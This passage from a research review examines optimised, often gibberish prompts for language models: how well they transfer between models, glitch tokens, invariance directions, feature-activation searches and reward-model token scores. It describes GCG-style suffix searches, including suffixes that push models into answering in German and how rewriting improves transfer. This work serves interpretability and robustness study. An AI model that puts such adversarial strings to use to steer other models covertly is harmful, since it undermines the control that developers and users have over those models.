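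| Transfer | KL on new model (nats) | Divided by KL on original model | Divided by KL from a search on new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M to 6.9B | 28.5 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| 6.9B to 70M | 18.0 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| 1.4B to 6.9B | 21.4 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| 6.9B to 1.4B | 22.3 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

The asymmetry between the smallest and largest models almost disappears under the second ratio, and the one between the 1.4-billion-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models reverses. Strings from a model of similar size still usually transfer better than strings from a much smaller or larger one.

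The distances are all large, however, so these strings are poor equivalents to begin with. Pythia models of every size also learned from the same data in the same order, so transfer between them can't show whether a string would work on a model trained on different text.

### A suffix that fails on a larger model

Transfer can also fail almost completely within a model family. Akar trained one 20-token suffix per model to make the model answer 20 English questions in German, then tested each suffix on related models with the same questions.

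| Suffix from | German answers on that model | New model | German answers on new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | Gemma-1.1-2B | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | Gemma-2-9B | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | Qwen3-4B | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | Llama-3.2-1B | 95% |

The suffix from Gemma-2-2B produced only one German answer in 20 on Gemma-2-9B. Akar notes that transfer worked better to models of similar or smaller size than to larger ones. But each source model contributed only one suffix, so a search with a different random seed might have given quite different results.

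Transfer to Gemma-2-9B improved much more when another model rewrote the suffix as fluent text halfway through the search. Whether GPT-5.5 or Llama-3.1-8B did the rewriting, the final suffix made Gemma-2-9B answer all 30 new questions in German. On Gemma-1.1-2B, it did so for 83.3 per cent. Transfer probably improved because the fluent text contained something like an ordinary instruction to use German, which any capable model can follow.

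The results don't fit this explanation perfectly. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the suffix only at the end of the search, the rewritten suffix produced no German answers on Gemma-2-2B, so a fluent rewrite doesn't necessarily preserve the instruction. Akar doesn't print the suffixes, so readers can't check whether they contained "German" or "Deutsch". Still, the improvement resembles what Feather and colleagues found for images and sounds, where metamers that people could recognise were more likely to work on other networks.

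### Do the surviving keywords explain transfer?

Many of Vicuna's strings contain enough English for another model or a person to guess the request. The garbled string for "Name two ways to aerate soil." contains "aerate soil" and "ways". The string for a request to create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform contains "data model for a driver on a car". Many of these words came from GPT-4's readable guesses, and the search kept them. A model could give a top-rated answer from the English words alone.

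Duan and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much the words contribute. On invented facts, shuffling lowered the new models' average from 0.98 to 0.54, and garbled text raised it to 0.80, recovering 59 per cent of the loss. In arithmetic, it recovered 44 per cent. Keywords in random order can't account for this improvement, just as they couldn't on the models used in the search.

The rest of the effect may not come from hidden features, because the search may have restored some of the word order or added related words. For example, one statement is that the stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week. Its garbled version has "The", "stock" and "price" in their original order and the German word "durch", which can mean "by", right after "20%". Both would help any model that knows English and some German. To test the explanation, researchers could give the same five models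 only the surviving words, in the order they appear in the garbled string.

Cherepanova and Zou's strings depend less obviously on shared words. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target text, and the number of shared tokens had no statistically significant relation to success. But that result concerns success on the model used in the search, so it doesn't show whether strings with few shared words also work on other models. The count also misses related words such as "wiki".

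### Controls that would settle the matter

An untrained network would be a better control if the search targeted an output the network already produces. Researchers could take its most likely continuation of a random prompt and search for a different prompt that produces the same continuation. If this worked as well as in a trained model, such pairs would be little evidence about what the trained model had learned. When comparing output distributions, researchers would also need to measure the distance between the outputs of unrelated prompts in the same network, to avoid mistaking uniformly flat outputs for a match. Pythia includes models saved at many stages of training, so running the same search on them could show when garbled equivalents become easier to find.

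To find out whether transfer depends on shared training data, researchers would need models with the same architecture and vocabulary but different data, as well as models that differ only in their random starting parameters. If strings transferred between models with different starting parameters but not between models with different data, the equivalence would come from what the models learned. If they transferred equally well in both cases, the cause could be the architecture or something common to most text. The starting parameters may also matter, since many of the collisions that Song and colleagues found failed on a second BERT that differed only in its random seed.

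Repeated searches would show which parts of a string the model requires and which arose by chance in the search. Kervadec and colleagues ran ten searches per task with different random seeds, and on average about nine of the resulting prompts for OPT-1.3b exceeded 10 per cent accuracy. Many different strings can therefore work for the same task. Melamed and colleagues' results suggest what such strings might have in common. For a request to define artificial intelligence in one sentence, four versions of their search reached between 2.7 and 3.7 nats. Each string contained recognisable pieces of "artificial" or "intelligence", including the one from a search that started from arbitrary tokens.

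If content words are what repeated searches have in common, the decisive experiment is to remove them. The experiment would have to bar translations, fragments and close synonyms as well as the exact words, because the search can use those instead. Duan and colleagues report much worse results when they barred the original tokens and started from other text, but those results still need a comparison across models. If strings with no recognisable link to the request still matched its output distribution and transferred to models with different training data, that would be strong evidence that models share features people can't read. If such strings worked only on the model used in the search, the transfer seen so far would probably depend on ordinary language left in the garbled prompts.

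## What unnatural prompts say about behaviour on ordinary text

Users rarely type strings like the ones in these experiments, so a model's response to them may have little to do with its response to ordinary text. The best argument for studying them anyway is that the search doesn't require a person to guess which changes matter. To learn what a model ignores, researchers would normally test a list of changes, such as synonyms and typos, but a search over the whole vocabulary can find equivalences nobody thought to list. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used such a search to study a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to "for example", and found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it strongly. Finding this in existing text would have meant scanning a very large collection.

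The argument against drawing conclusions about ordinary text from unnatural prompts is that training fits a model only to the text in its training data. The model's behaviour on other strings is a by-product of that fit, so two such strings may produce the same output without revealing anything about how the model handles normal sentences.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

The clearest examples are tokens that rarely or never occur in the training data. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across them while developing a prompt search. They clustered the token embeddings of GPT models, looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, and kept finding the same odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". ChatGPT replied "distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", and "182" when asked to repeat "TheNitromeFan".

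They then asked an early GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and retested the few thousand apparent failures on ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website". The other 133 or so made the models stall or produce unrelated words or insults.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that OpenAI built the vocabulary from scraped web text but trained the models on more carefully selected text. Many of the odd tokens look like usernames or data from online shops, which may have been filtered out of the training text. Training updates a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text, so these tokens kept nearly arbitrary vectors. "Distribute" is what the later layers produce from a vector they were not trained to handle. If a search found that swapping "SolidGoldMagikarp"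 for "distribute" left an output unchanged, the swap would count as an invariance, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model uses "distribute" in a normal sentence.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, confirmed the link with training. For OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, measures based on the embeddings closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. They also tried to make the model repeat each of 49,575 tokens, and counted the 191 whose probability stayed below 1 per cent as under-trained. Across the models they studied, such tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

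Under-trained tokens are too few to explain most garbled prompts. Among the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens, Land and Bartolo confirmed only 14 as under-trained in a Pythia model of nearly seven billion parameters and 20 in Llama 2 7B, a close relative of Vicuna-7B. Melamed and colleagues also got equally good matches for Vicuna after removing almost half its vocabulary. But the broader worry that garbled prompts are unlike ordinary text remains, because familiar tokens can form unfamiliar combinations, as they do in Pythia's garbled strings.

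One test is whether garbled prompts produce unusual activity inside the model. *GlitchProber* (2024) reports that problem tokens trigger abnormal attention patterns and feed-forward activations, and uses these signals to train a classifier that finds more problem tokens. If the same classifier classified garbled prompts as normal, there would be less reason to worry about untrained regions.

Newer models still have problem tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It uses a much broader definition, under which a token fails if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this standard, 17.2 per cent of tokens fail in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 11.9 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B, but many of these may be ordinary words that the model merely can't spell. Replacing each problem token with other tokens that spell exactly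 the same text repaired 85.1 per cent of the failures on average across ten models. The model therefore responds differently to identical text, whereas it responds similarly to a garbled prompt and its readable counterpart.

### Edits that people can read

The alternative is to choose the types of change in advance and keep the text readable. In *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, Rawal and Toneva (2023) did this with synonyms and typos. They decided against searching for arbitrary inputs with matching hidden states, because the results would make no linguistic sense.

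For each sentence, they searched the permitted edits for those that changed a reference model's output probabilities least. "A man laughs out loud" might become "A man laughs out luod". They then gave both versions to a second model. Their main score, Hard-SCoPE, is the share of pairs that leave the second model's top prediction unchanged, among those that left the reference model's unchanged. Two models can score highly even if they disagree about every sentence, because the score compares each model's predictions only with its own. A variant, Soft-SCoPE, also measures whether the edit shifts both models' probabilities in a similar way.

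Large models shared many of the invariances found in models of all sizes, but only other large models shared the invariances found in large models. The transfer of garbled strings between models shows no such clear pattern. Distilling BERT into a smaller model reduced its invariance to typos more than its invariance to synonyms. These findings are easy to interpret because typos are familiar. But the search picks the least harmful edits it can find, so the results don't show that a model ignores typos in general.

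Two papers from the University of Nebraska Omaha apply readable edits to hidden states. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, compare paraphrases of a sentence with edits that change its meaning. For every edit, they record how far the last token's hidden state moves, then look for directions v that maximise

λ(v) = (vᵀ S_change v) / (vᵀ S_keep v).

The ratio divides the average squared movement along v when the meaning changes by the average squared movement along v when the text is paraphrased. Suppose that paraphrases move a two-number hidden state (a, b) by 0.1 along a and 2 along b, while changes of meaning move it by 1 along a and 2 along b. The ratio is 100 for a and 1 for b. The paper calls a direction like a "invariant" because rewording hardly moves the state along it. The paper reports that changes of meaning mostly move the state in directions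 other than those associated with paraphrasing, and that interventions suggest the invariant part plays a causal role.

The ratio can also be high for a direction that none of the paraphrases test. There are far fewer paraphrases than dimensions, so the denominator is zero in many directions, and the researchers add a small constant to stabilise the calculation. A direction may therefore seem insensitive to wording only because nobody tried the wording that would affect it. A search over arbitrary tokens could look for such wording.

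Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, use a larger collection of 1,400 original sentences, each with about 24 rewrites and 21 changes of meaning. The rewrites are in eight styles, including formal, casual, passive and question form. The changes of meaning include negation and altered names, quantities and times. For seven models, the researchers learned 256 directions, which they call atoms, and described each change of meaning using 32 of them.

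The table reports selectivity and, in the last two columns, the results of a causal test described below. Selectivity is the response to changes of meaning divided by the response to rewrites, so a value above 1 means that changes of meaning have a larger effect than rewrites.

| Model | Selectivity, random directions | Selectivity, atoms | Effect of removing atoms | Effect of adding atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
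| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 1.27 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 1.88 | 0.099 | 0.141 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 1.59 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.63 | 0.177 | 0.152 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.86 | 2.05 | 0.074 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.290 | 0.284 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.84 | 1.68 | 0.169 | 0.145 |

The values for random directions are all below 1, so rewording a sentence generally moves the last hidden state further than changing its meaning does. This is plausible because turning a statement into a question can change the whole sentence, while negating it may add only one word. A large distance between a garbled prompt and its twin is therefore poor evidence that the model extracts different meanings from them.

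For the causal test, Ahtesham and Zhong took 500 pairs of an original sentence and a version with a changed meaning. They subtracted the 32 atoms' contribution from the changed version's hidden state and measured how far the next-token predictions moved back towards the original's:

R = 1 − KL(original ‖ altered) / KL(original ‖ changed).

A value of 1 would mean a complete return and 0 would mean no progress. The medians ranged from 0.074 to 0.290, while two controls stayed within 0.013 of zero. Adding the atoms to the original had similar effects in the opposite direction. The atoms therefore influence the predictions, but most of the gap remains. Selectivity is a poor guide to this influence. Removing the atoms had the smallest effect in GLM, where they are most selective, and the largest in DeepSeek, where they are least selective.

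The controls used other atoms or the same atoms with scrambled weights. Neither control matches the actual difference between the two hidden states. Subtracting any large part of that difference should bring the predictions closer to those for the original prompt. A fairer control would therefore subtract an equally large part of the difference that is not captured by the atoms.

The atoms worked reasonably well beyond the edits used to learn them. When the researchers left out two styles of rewriting at a time, selectivity on those styles was between 1.13 and 3.32. On new sentences it ranged from 0.96 to 1.76, with only DeepSeek falling below 1. But the unseen styles were also fluent English, and readable edits can't reveal equivalences that their designers would never think to write.

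A search for garbled prompts can find those equivalences, but people often can't tell what the new string means, so they can't say whether the change should have mattered. Researchers could combine the two methods by measuring whether the difference between a garbled prompt and its readable counterpart lies along the atoms. If garbled prompts act like unusual paraphrases, the atoms should respond to that difference no more than to ordinary rewrites.

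### Searching for what activates one feature

Prompt search can also target a single quantity inside a model. Researchers have long done this with image networks, adjusting a picture until it strongly activates a chosen unit, a method known as feature visualisation. The version by Thompson and colleagues, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends GCG to look for a prompt t of n tokens that maximises

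f(t) + (λ/n) log P(t).

Here f(t) is the activation of the chosen feature and P(t) is the probability the model gives to the prompt. EPO runs with eight values of λ at once, from 0.1 to 10, and so shows how much activation each level of readability costs. (*ContextBench* (2025) describes a later variant that keeps the most activating tokens and has a second model fill in fluent text around them.)

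The table shows some of the 12-token prompts that EPO found for the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B. Surprise is the average −log P per token. It averages 3.7 nats for 12-token stretches of the Pile, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

| Distinctive part of the prompt | Surprise (nats per token) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "(For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
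| "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| "example," after a jumble of symbols | 8.16 | 10.16 |

Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with the 64 most activating passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a surprise of about 4 nats, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the passages did. For random directions in the hidden states, however, the passages did slightly better than EPO's prompts when limited to 6 nats. The results also varied by chance between runs, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs on the "example" neuron.

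Maximising a feature shows what activates it but reveals only some of its invariances. The invariances at activation level c are the changes to a prompt that keep its activation within some tolerance of c, and a search for the maximum explores only the highest levels. The table contains one equivalent pair, "so for example" and "example f.ie.", with activations of 7.34 and 7.43. They are equivalent only for this neuron, and the rest of the model may respond to them quite differently.

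High activations can also give a misleading picture of the lower ones. Above 5, this neuron responds almost only to phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produce activations of up to 5. Instead of looking only at the maxima, researchers could map the invariances by minimising (f(t) − c)² for several values of c, starting from many different texts.

Cardoso and colleagues developed another method, ADAPT, which combines GCG's swaps with tokens to which the model assigns high probability. They tested it on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits hidden states into many directions, each of which ideally corresponds to a single concept. ADAPT produced a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of the features and than EPO on 78.6 per cent.

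Three raters, including one of the researchers, then judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed the relevant pattern. Even with plain GCG, the pattern was easier to recognise in prompts with higher activations (a correlation of 0.645). When a prompt activated a feature more strongly than any passage in the dataset did, the pattern was nearly always clear. Optimised text can therefore be interpretable, at least when the target is narrow. However, the raters could see an explanation of each feature and some typical passages, which made their task much easier than working out the feature from the prompt alone.

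### Scoring every token

When inputs are very short, researchers can test every possible one, so the result doesn't depend on a search method. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A reward model gives each reply a single score, which developers use to train chat models. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply, about 256,000 tokens for the models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3.

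A small Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The Llama-based model also gave almost the same very low score to "homosexuals" (−11.31) and ".assertFalse", a piece of program code (−11.43). The researchers suspect that words for minority groups occur disproportionately in the replies that training marks as bad. This example supports searching without a list, because the search revealed an important and understandable equivalence that few people would have thought to check.

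As with semantic collisions, equal scores are only weak evidence that a model treats two tokens as equivalent. Christian and colleagues also asked models for the best and the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, while "sonder" (an invented word for the realisation that strangers have lives as rich as one's own), "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both. The scores for "worst" are therefore not simply the reverse of those for "best", and two tokens with equal scores on one question may have different scores on the other.

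Christian and colleagues used GCG to search for longer replies that score highly. For a prompt asking for the best thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave 9.68 to an ungrammatical reply that included "authentic Love" and "imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!". Reward models normally score full replies, so their scores for isolated words and broken sentences don't directly show how they would judge ordinary answers. The researchers also caution that the effect of these scores on chat models trained with them is unclear.

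### Can readable prompts do as well?

If readable prompts could match garbled ones, there would be less reason to study gibberish. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that gibberish results from asking the wrong question. The usual search looks for the prompt q that makes an answer a most probable. They look instead for prompts that are probable given the answer, using Bayes' rule:

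P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) P(q).

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 after a garbled string and 0.5 after a readable question. If it gives the string itself a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the question 10⁻²⁰, the question followed by the answer is more than 10¹⁹ times as probable as the string followed by the answer. Garbled prompts matter little to average behaviour on ordinary text because such text almost never contains them.

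The researchers tested the method on 371 questions with short factual answers, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fine-tuned on similar questions. A second copy of the model, trained to write backwards, made a first guess at each question from its answer. The program then repeatedly proposed replacing, inserting or deleting tokens. It accepted or rejected each proposal using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which in the long run visits prompts in proportion to P(q | a).

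The resulting prompts were the most fluent and made the answer only slightly less probable than the real question did. Plain GCG made the answer more probable than the real question did, but its prompts were gibberish. A language model acting as judge preferred the new method's prompt in 329 of the 371 cases. That result exaggerates the new method's advantage, because the judge had instructions to consider naturalness and non-English characters, and the competing searches had started from random tokens. When GCG with a readability penalty also started from the backwards model's guess, it came close to the new method.

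Readable prompts can therefore nearly match real questions at producing one short answer, at least in this small model. Plain GCG prompts still make the answer more probable, and the test doesn't cover whole output distributions. Melamed and colleagues had earlier found that making prompts readable usually made it harder to match a distribution. A readable prompt may also differ in meaning from the original question. For "who won the 2018 formula 1 french grand pix tournament", the new method produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century".

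### What one pair can support

For the same question about the French Grand Prix, GCG found a string that begins "Bin whose_copy accused" and ends "Trading driver". The fine-tuned Llama model answers it with "Sebastian Vettel", the answer listed in the dataset, although Lewis Hamilton won the race. This shows that the model can give that name without a readable question. We would have to check the model's own answer to the real question before saying even that the two prompts have the same most likely continuation.

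The pair doesn't show that the model treats the string as a question about the French race. The dataset also lists Vettel as the answer to "who is the youngest formula 1 world champion", so the string fits that question equally well. The word "driver" may be the main reason for the answer, since the readable prompt about professional racing drivers also produces Vettel. An experimenter could test this by comparing the output distributions for the string, the two questions and the words "racing driver". If the string's distribution is no closer to that of the French question than to that of "racing driver", there is no reason to think that the string stands for that question in particular.

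Testing whether the string conveys the same information as the question requires a follow-up, such as asking in which country the race took place. Testing whether the model processes both in the same way requires swapping hidden states between the two prompts. Testing whether the equivalence comes from the model's training requires repeating the search on this model and on others, including the same Llama model before fine-tuning.

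Claims about a model's behaviour on ordinary text should be tested on such text. If "driver" alone makes this model more likely to name Vettel, the model should also name him too often when answering ordinary questions about other drivers. An experimenter could collect a few hundred such questions, count the wrong answers that name Vettel, and repeat the test with the questions reworded to avoid "driver". If rewording made these errors rarer, the garbled string would have revealed a real weakness in the model's everyday behaviour. If the model rarely named Vettel in either version, the string's effect would probably be limited to unusual inputs.
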